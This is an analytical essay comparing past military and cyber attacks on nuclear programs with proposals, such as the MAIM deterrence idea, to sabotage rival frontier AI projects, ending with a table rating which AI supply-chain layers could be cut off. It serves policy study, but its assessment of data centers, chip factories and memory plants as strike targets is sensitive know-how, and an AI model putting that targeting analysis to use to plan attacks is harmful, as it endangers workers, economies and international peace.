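# What counterproliferation campaigns imply for sabotaging rival AI projects

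## What are counterproliferation campaigns, and why compare AI projects with them?

Counterproliferation means active measures a state takes to stop or slow a rival's weapons program, from covert disruption to military strikes. Treaties, inspections and export controls have the same aim but are called nonproliferation. The word "counterproliferation" entered official American use in the early 1990s, but the practice is older. During the Second World War, Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway because German physicists wanted the heavy water for a reactor. States have since bombed reactors, planted malicious code in an enrichment plant and killed scientists. Since 2025, a number of strategists have argued that governments may come to treat the most advanced AI projects the same way, and a few have argued that governments should prepare to do so.

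Sabotage here means any deliberate damage to a project, whether covert or open, cyber or physical. A kinetic attack, such as a missile strike, destroys things physically. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack targets a threat that may arise later. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue about how imminent the danger was. Its bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive. Lawyers and diplomats accept pre-emption far more readily than prevention, so governments that strike early tend to claim that they were pre-empting an attack.

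Deterrence also comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty, as a prison sentence discourages burglary. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a good lock does. The nuclear standoff of the Cold War relied on punishment. Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, each superpower could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. A standing threat to wreck a weapons program works mainly by denial, because the program's owner could spend the money and get nothing for it.

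### The two programs side by side

A nuclear weapons program must obtain fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), design a weapon that brings it together fast enough to explode, and make that weapon small and rugged enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. Obtaining fissile material is usually the bottleneck, and most of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants that made it. The material can be uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the useful isotope, and weapons generally need about 90 percent, so enrichment plants spin uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges to raise the share. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant then separates it out.

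A frontier AI program, one that aims to train a model at or beyond the current state of the art, begins with compute, the computing power of specialized AI chips. The developer installs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, some of which draw as much electricity as a city. It also gathers data, which includes text, code, images and problems for the model to practice on. Researchers run small experiments to test which methods work, then commit to a training run, in which the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model over weeks or months. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume after a failure. The training run produces the weights, the final values of those numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running it, for customers or for the developer's own research, is called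 inference.

| | Nuclear weapons program | Frontier AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Compute, and power to run it |
| Main plant | Enrichment halls, reactors, separation plants | Data centers |
| People | Physicists and engineers, mostly in state employment | Researchers and engineers, mostly in company employment |
| Slow step | Producing enough fissile material | Acquiring chips and building sites, then the training run |
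| Product | A limited stock of physical weapons | Weights, a file that its holder can copy |
| Use | Deterrence or war | Inference for commerce, research and military work |

The resemblance lies in the upper half of the table. Both programs put scarce, expensive equipment into large buildings and need skilled people to run it. The extent of the resemblance is disputed. The speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, argued that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures, whereas advanced AI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities around the world. That is a fair point about AI in general, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where the sites are enormous. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers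 as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. It reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was chosen because it supported American military and intelligence operations. So states do now attack data centers in wartime, though Iran was hitting a cloud provider and was not trying to stop anyone from training a model.

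### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes the most developed case for sabotage as strategy. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang meant this partly as a description, because they believe the great powers are already in this position, even if they don't realize it. Their strategy has three parts: deterrence, strengthening one's own economy and military through AI, and keeping dangerous capabilities away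 from rogue actors.

In September 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the reasoning for critics. It argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use; in the paper's example, Russia would not trust American assurances. Even a lead of a few months could bring this about, because automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help, could widen it. Hendrycks and Khoja reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for the fully autonomous form. A state could also lose control of a recursion, which would give even its allies a reason to object.

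Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals have the means for sabotage as well as the motive. They say that frontier training needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, that most developers have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all of this would take time and money that the developer wants for the race. If they are right about both motive and means, rivals will threaten sabotage with or without a doctrine, and the remaining task for policy is to make those threats orderly.

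The 2025 strategy lays out a ladder of escalation for that purpose. The lowest rung is espionage, through which a state learns how far its rival has got. The next is covert sabotage to degrade the project. If that fails, or if the attacker wants to make a point, it can move to open cyberattacks on data centers and their supporting infrastructure, and then to physical strikes on the data centers. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI. Most of the ladder is denial, since each of the middle rungs makes the project more likely to fail, and only the top rung is plainly punishment.

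Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the lower rungs of the ladder, where interference is early and limited, to signal alarm and a readiness to go further, and to push the rival into spending on protection. They want states to combine the ladder with talks about red lines, the thresholds that would bring a response if crossed, and with ways to verify what each side is doing. They consider "AGI" too vague to be a useful threshold and propose a recursion instead, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation without people. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to step in, but David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days to weeks. Other critics doubt that a determined state would back down.

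The name MAIM invites comparison with MAD, and several critics have argued that MAIM doesn't meet MAD's conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel is a teaching device. MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM disrupts a project before it matures, so their model for it is "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They argue that MAIM therefore needs no assured retaliation and can deter even if nobody can prove who did the damage. MAIM also has a more modest aim than MAD, since it is only supposed to hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states can set up something more verifiable.

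"Preemption" is a generous word for this under the definitions above. An attack on a recursion that was weeks from producing superintelligence might count as pre-emptive, but an attack on a half-built data center would be preventive. The attacks on Iran's program were also preventive, insofar as Iran had no weapon ready to use. The original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage". Under either label, if MAIM resembles the campaign against Iran, the relevant evidence is the record of attacks on weapons programs rather than the single Cold War case. That record is longer and messier, and it includes many disappointments.

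### From proposal to policy debate

The idea of bombing data centers predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban on dangerous training. Think tanks now discuss military action too. By December 2025 a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed military preemption as one pole of the policy debate, with an AI "Manhattan Project" among the other positions; CNAS (2025) urged humility about both. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* modeled the American-Chinese race as a game and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth. That result is not very surprising, because the basic model is a one-shot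 Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The paper's more informative finding is that adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a first strike each made the rivalry less stable.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, published on August 27, 2026, is the clearest sign of movement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Newspapers, think tanks and commentators have since attributed different claims to Stokes, so this section goes through their accounts in order.

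Stokes makes nine recommendations in the executive summary. They include running a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI, opening diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. The summary does not mention strikes. It also rejects a premise that MAIM relies on, that either country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI. Stokes argues that the winner would still have to turn the capability into wealth and power, and might fail. He adds that AGI is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. If so, it would be hard to time an intervention just before AGI arrives.

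The body of the report discusses strikes among other options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centers, and asks the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes, would be feasible. He warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed, and calls it the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* opens with that sentence.

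At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn the science and work backwards from it to policy. Such planning makes the option more available, but he did not call for an attack.

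The Star's headline on the proposal, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), kept the word "consider". Six days later, the headline of the TechRadar story by Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, dropped it and attributed the imperative to a "Former Obama Admin Official". (Stokes had served on Vice President Biden's national security staff, according to USCC's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024).) The reaction in China was to the proposal in its strongest form. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the state-run *Global Times*, warned that China would respond to an attack on its data centers by firing missiles at the American mainland, as reported in SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu holds no office and doesn't speak for any ministry, but the episode is a small illustration of how the other side can see contingency planning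 for sabotage as a threat.

The exercise that Stokes wants could build on RAND's "Day After AGI" series, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants face an AI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a government response. RAND models the sessions on meetings of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body of the National Security Council.

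### What might carry over

If we take Iran as the model for AI, four of the lessons from the nuclear cases might carry over.

The most basic lesson of counterproliferation campaigns is to hit equipment rather than knowledge. A bomb can wreck a centrifuge hall, but the engineers still know how to build another, so attackers have looked for chokepoints, which are essential inputs that come from few suppliers or sites and take a long time to replace. For AI, the obvious candidates are chips and power. Weapons programs also rely partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, and a program that depends on a few people who have it may suffer badly from losing them. Whether AI developers depend on anyone in this way is an open question, and automated AI research could change the answer.

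An attack is also more likely to delay a project than to end it. States that lose a facility can rebuild it, sometimes with more determination. Delay may matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear cases if leads are only months long and a short pause can reverse them, or less if the victim recovers in weeks. A covert attack can also let the victim say nothing and so avoid a war, which is the reasoning behind Stokes's remark about cyberattacks.

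AI also has features with no close nuclear counterpart. First, training doesn't have to happen in one place. In distributed training, a single run is spread over several data centers, usually with one owner. In decentralized training, it is spread over scattered machines connected over the internet, often with many owners. The further developers take this, the less any one building matters. Second, weights can be copied. A country's enriched uranium is a physical stock that can burn or be buried under rubble, while a model's weights can be stored in many places at once, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model.

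The third difference is ownership. Governments ran the nuclear programs that other governments attacked, whereas companies run most frontier AI projects. Their data centers may also serve banks, hospitals and customers abroad, so an attacker trying to stop one training run could do considerable damage to ordinary economic activity, including in countries uninvolved in the dispute.

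## What did past attacks on nuclear programs achieve?

*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The table takes its older cases mainly from that survey and adds Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the recent strikes on Iran.

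| Target | Means | Nuclear-armed target? | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant, occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Commandos, bombing, sinking of a ferry | No | A few months of production, from the 1943 bombing | Germany never built a working reactor |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iranian air raid | No | Little or none | Israel bombed the same reactor in 1981 |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air raid | No | Disputed, from ten years to less than zero | Covert weapons program |
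| Bushehr power plant, Iran, from 1984 | Iraqi air raids | No | No agreed figure | Russia finished the plant decades later |
| Many sites, Iraq, 1991 | American bombing in the Gulf War | No | Hard to separate from later inspections | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| Dimona, Israel, 1991 | Iraqi missiles | Yes, undeclared | None | Israel stayed out of the war |
| Zaafaraniyah plant, Iraq, 1993 | American cruise missiles | No | No figure; curtailed one enrichment method | More strikes in 1998 |
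| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli air raid | No | Syria never rebuilt it | Syria bulldozed the site |
| Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet | No | Disputed | Iran replaced the centrifuges |
| Several sites, Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes | No | Disputed, from under six months to about two years | Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | American and Israeli strikes | No | Unknown | Interim deal, renewed fighting, stalled talks |

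The table mostly covers two countries, Iraq and Iran, which account for eight of its eleven rows. Israel is the only nuclear-armed target, and the Iraqi missiles did not come close to hitting Dimona. The estimated delays matter most for a comparison with AI, but they are also the least reliable figures in the table.

### What the systematic studies found

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed the reactor in Syria. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines when states attack a nuclear program or come close to doing so. The data cover 1941 to 2000 and include cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but held back. This is a strength because a list of attacks alone can't show how the targets differed from programs that rivals did not attack.

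Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a history of violent conflict between the two states and an authoritarian government in the target state each make an attack, or serious consideration of one, much more likely. Fox and colleagues later reran their original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This rules out a computational error but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps coded their cases. The pair also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation doesn't deter attackers. Individual decisions don't always fit this pattern. Fuhrmann himself recounts that India gave up a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because officials feared condemnation.

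In their second study, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2011, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined whether attacks work, using 16 cases between 1942 and 2007. They included only attacks in which a state used force against facilities related to a weapons program in order to delay the bomb. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombs missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

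The finding that peacetime strikes cause a modest delay is less certain than it sounds. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), a summary for general readers, counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The finding therefore rests on two raids by the same air force, each against a single reactor that a foreign supplier was helping to build, and scholars still disagree about the first. Excluding the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 was also a judgment call, though a defensible one.

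Fuhrmann and Kreps's account of why some attacks succeeded is more useful than the average effect. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had each concentrated their facilities in one place, and Israel knew where. Both countries also depended on outside help, and an attack can scare suppliers off, as it did France after 1981. Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out in 2012 that Iran met none of these conditions. It had spread its program over many sites, had already hidden at least one of them, and had the engineers to rebuild. This account has held up better than their forecast. They thought an Israeli attack less likely than the press did, since Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, but the two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024 and Israel bombed the nuclear program the following year.

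The 2011 study also describes a paradox. The attacks that delayed nuclear programs were preventive. They came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian historian of nuclear programs, suggested in a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that early attacks do better because the effect depends on how much a state has already mastered. A state that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start over and may struggle to find another supplier. Results are mixed for a state that is partway there. A state that can already produce its own fissile material will rebuild quickly, and an attack may settle an internal argument in favor of building the bomb. She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, and it can't be much more, because by her stricter standard there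 had been only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned?*, written after the 2025 strikes, also says that attacks have worked best against early-stage programs.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had the reactor under safeguards, meaning regular checks that nobody was diverting material to weapons. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

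Israel has claimed that the raid set Iraq back by at least ten years, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, which disputes the figure. Many American officials came to share the Israeli view. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. The view has a sensible basis, because Iraq had lost its main potential source of plutonium and France never replaced it.

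Braut-Hegghammer (2011), however, used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, while also forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before June 1981, Iraq had no dedicated organization, staff or funding for acquiring nuclear weapons, according to an article that Media Matters quotes. Political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her work in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Iraq wanted it mainly for the know-how, which it could have used later in a bigger reactor that inspectors did not watch.

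The American investigators who searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion came to a similar view. Their Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it drove Iraq to clandestine uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine, wrote that the covert effort involved 5,000 people. Braut-Hegghammer judges that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

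The raid seems to have made Iraq want the bomb more while making the bomb harder to get. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Iraq had no bomb ten years after the raid, but those ten years don't measure the delay, which is the time between when Iraq would have had a weapon without the raid and when it would have had one after it. Nobody observed either date, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program first. Iraq was also at war with Iran until 1988, which gave Saddam Hussein a separate reason to want a bomb. Still, the determined effort began within months of the raid, and there is fairly strong evidence that little was under way before then, so the claim of a ten-year delay looks hard to defend.

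The attack also made the program harder to monitor. Inspectors had been visiting Osirak, but Iraq hid most of its later nuclear work. In 1991 some Iraqi facilities escaped the American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Iran in 2025 was near the opposite end of Braut-Hegghammer's range. It had mastered enrichment and buried one of its plants inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign on June 13, and on June 22 the United States attacked nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that early intelligence assessments and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, suggested a setback of perhaps only months.

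Estimates of the delay differed even within the American government. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at less than six months, according to QOSHE's *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions*. The encyclopedia entry *2025 United States strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* gives both that figure and other American officials' estimate of around two years. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the leaked assessment to imply that Iran could have a weapon in nine months. This is consistent with a delay of just under six months if Iran had been a little over three months from a weapon before the strikes.

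Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people measuring different things. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the range of estimates to uncertainty over whether the strikes had destroyed the facilities, cut Iran off from its uranium or left underground infrastructure intact. Rebuilding an enrichment industry could take years, but making one bomb from surviving uranium in a small, undiscovered plant could take much less time. An official who wants to advertise success will naturally quote the estimate for rebuilding the industry, which may be accurate.

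The uranium matters so much because Iran had already finished the harder part of enrichment. Getting from natural uranium to 60 percent takes far more work than going from there to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. An analysis in War on the Rocks estimated that the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten weapons if enriched further, and noted that Iran had stored it in tunnels at Isfahan that the strikes did not structurally damage. Within a day of the U.S. attack, American officials conceded that they did not know what had happened to the uranium, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Outside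 the Beltway's *How Effective Were U.S. Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Facilities?*

### Where Iran's program stands in late 2026

Even the governments that carried out the strikes did not consider the problem solved. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after Trump had called its nuclear program obliterated. Trump said a key reason was to prevent Iran from getting a bomb, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). Iran retaliated against targets including sites in the Gulf states, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

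Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on April 8. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum in which Iran repeated its commitment never to build nuclear weapons. Both sides agreed that Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and they left future enrichment to a final deal. The truce broke down two weeks after it was announced, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). In July American intelligence analysts described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, and expected that further strikes would not soften Tehran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

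By October the United States and Iran were both threatening to escalate. Trump had threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear facility, and press reports described American plans to resume bombing with a very large air-blast weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) judged that weapon unlikely to significantly damage the site. On November 12 Trump announced that the United States did not need a deal, and he reassigned Vice President Vance, who had been part of the negotiations.

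The June 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant that inspectors had known well, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, in Al-Monitor, 2026). The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In November 2026, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where it believes Iran keeps its uranium, and asked for access. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) concludes that the war did not destroy the program.

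Inspectors have been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to a joint American, British, French and German statement reported on November 19 in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Since February they have visited only the Bushehr power plant. On November 18, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had stopped. Iran's mission in Vienna added that it had no assurance that attackers would not use what inspectors learned. Western governments regard this as an excuse, and it may partly be one, but any country would have the same concern after two rounds of bombing.

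It is still unclear whether the attacks have brought an Iranian bomb nearer. In June 2026 Western officials judged the risk of a covert weapons effort to be higher than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. President Pezeshkian denies that Iran wants a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that between late 2023 and early 2025 Iranian leaders saw their near-bomb capability as both a protection and a danger, and chose to advance weapons work quietly rather than dash for a bomb. A fair estimate of how long the strikes delayed a bomb would have to assume that slow pace, because assuming a dash would make them look far more successful.

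### What the record can and cannot show about AI

There are few cases, and they are not independent. Iran dispersed and buried its facilities at least partly because it had seen Osirak attacked, so that attack's success made later ones less likely to succeed.

Attackers also tend to choose easier targets, which makes strikes look more effective than they would be against a typical program. Israel hit Iraq and Syria when each had one essential site, while governments that considered attacking harder targets, such as China's program in the early 1960s or North Korea's in 1994, mostly decided against it. States also attack the rivals they fear most, which biases the record in the other direction because those rivals may be the most determined to rebuild. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

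Countries whose nuclear programs were attacked were nearly always under other pressures too. Iraq faced war, sanctions and intrusive inspections after 1990, and Iran has faced sanctions, killings of its scientists, two bombing campaigns and several rounds of diplomacy. Any estimate of how many months one of these delayed a program is a guess. These guesses often come from the attackers, who want credit, or from the target, which has reasons to look either stronger or more harmless than it is.

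Planners can use such a record to decide what to look for in a target. Israel's two peacetime raids hit programs that had one main site at a known location, relied on a foreign supplier and were years from a weapon. Anyone who proposes to sabotage an AI project can check it against those conditions, and it will probably meet only some of them. For instance, frontier developers depend on a handful of chip suppliers, but the developers in the United States and China are experienced and unlikely to give up after one setback.

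Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja would place the red line at an intelligence recursion, which comes late in a project's development, whereas the attacks that delayed nuclear programs came early. They also want to combine the threat of sabotage with ways to verify what rivals are doing. In Iran, inspectors lost most of their access because of the attacks, and the attackers now know less about the uranium than before. A rival AI developer could also respond to sabotage by restricting access, although verification that both sides had agreed on before any attack might survive better.

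The nuclear cases cannot provide an estimate of how long sabotage would delay a rival's AI project, because specialists disagree even about whether the best-studied raid slowed Iraq's program or sped it up. The cases also don't show that sabotage is futile, since Syria never rebuilt its bombed reactor. And they include no successful attack on the program of a nuclear-armed state, which both the United States and China would be attacking if they struck each other's data centers.

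## Which physical parts of an AI program could an attacker cut off?

Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria each destroyed a reactor that the owner could not easily replace. Whether part of an AI program is a similar chokepoint depends on five properties. It has to be necessary, so that the program cannot switch to something else; scarce, so that the owner cannot simply buy more; concentrated in a few hands or places; visible enough for an attacker to find; and slow to replace. These are all matters of degree, but a part that falls far short on one can be a poor target even if it meets the other four. For example, few governments would risk a war over a part that the owner could replace within a month.

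The heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway was a fairly good chokepoint in Germany's wartime nuclear program. German physicists needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. They had ruled out graphite after a misleading measurement, so they relied on heavy water, and Vemork was the only plant in Europe that made it in quantity. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain destroyed the production cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the plant was producing again within months. American bombers hit it that November, the Germans abandoned it, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany. Most historians doubt that Germany would have built a bomb even without these attacks, since the German army had concluded by 1942 that a weapon would come too late for the war, and the program never got full-scale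 funding. An attacker can therefore find a real chokepoint and still gain little if the program was unlikely to succeed anyway.

Fissile material meets all five criteria. No nuclear weapon works without it, and no state can buy weapons-grade uranium on an open market. Most programs make their fissile material in a few plants that take years to build. It is weakest on visibility, because Iran hid enrichment plants for years, though foreign intelligence agencies eventually found the main ones.

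No layer of AI hardware suits an attacker as well. The table roughly rates each layer. It omits necessity as a criterion because frontier AI needs every layer.

| Layer | Scarce? | Concentrated? | Visible? | Time to replace | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Yes | One firm makes the most advanced kind | Yes | Many years | Every advanced chipmaker |
| Chip factories | Yes | Over 90 percent of leading-edge output is in Taiwan | Yes | About four years | Most of the world economy |
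| Memory and packaging | Yes | Three firms make the memory | Yes | Years | Nearly all AI developers |
| Installed chips | Yes, but supply is growing fast | By owner and country, less so by site | Partly | Months, if factories still run | Cloud customers |
| Data center buildings | Partly | Dozens of large sites | Yes | One to three and a half years | Cloud customers |
| Power and cooling | More in the United States than in China | Varies | Yes | Months to years | Others on the same grid |

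### Machines and factories

Advanced chips are made using lithography, in which a machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the densest chips require. China cannot buy them, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expects that China probably won't have its own equivalents until after 2030. If a country with China's money and motive needs that long to build its own, the machines are at least as hard to replace as an enrichment plant.

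An attack on the manufacturer would take years to slow AI down, though, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would work faster and without violence. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a survey of the AI supply chain by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes how the bill would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories. Without maintenance and spare parts, the machines would degrade and eventually fail.

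The factories are also concentrated geographically. Taiwan produces more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*, and TSMC dominates that production. Chipmakers label each generation of chips in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Rhodium Group calculates that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometers is more than eleven times the 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and its manufacturer SMIC. A new factory takes years to reach volume production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

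An attack on Taiwan's factories would stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips and cause an economic disaster for nearly everyone. A 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, cited by TechSpot, forecast an 11 percent fall in American output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies faced such a disruption and found that they generally had no good short-term options. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States, so a Chinese leader who attacked the factories to slow American AI would have to accept greater damage at home.

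China's advanced chip factories are the closest thing in AI to an enrichment plant. There are few of them, they contain foreign machines that China would struggle to replace, and they belong to the rival rather than to a supplier that both sides use. But attacking them would mean bombing the mainland of a nuclear-armed state, and the gain would be small. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

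### Memory and packaging

An AI processor is of little use without memory that can feed it data fast enough. Manufacturers stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then mount the stacks beside the processor on a base with thousands of fine connections. This mounting step is called advanced packaging. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make and package its processors, so a disaster in Taiwan would disrupt both steps. Three companies make HBM. According to Rhodium Group, SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, have about 85 percent of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest.

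High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chips. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, projects that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even at that pace, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

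An attack on the Korean memory plants would mainly hurt American developers and their suppliers. Export controls have the side effect of giving China less reason to leave those plants alone. China can no longer lawfully buy HBM, so a disruption would hurt it less than before, although its electronics industry still needs the ordinary memory that the same companies make.

### Installed chips and new chips

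An attacker can cut off the supply of new chips or disable the chips already running in data centers, and can do either without affecting the other.

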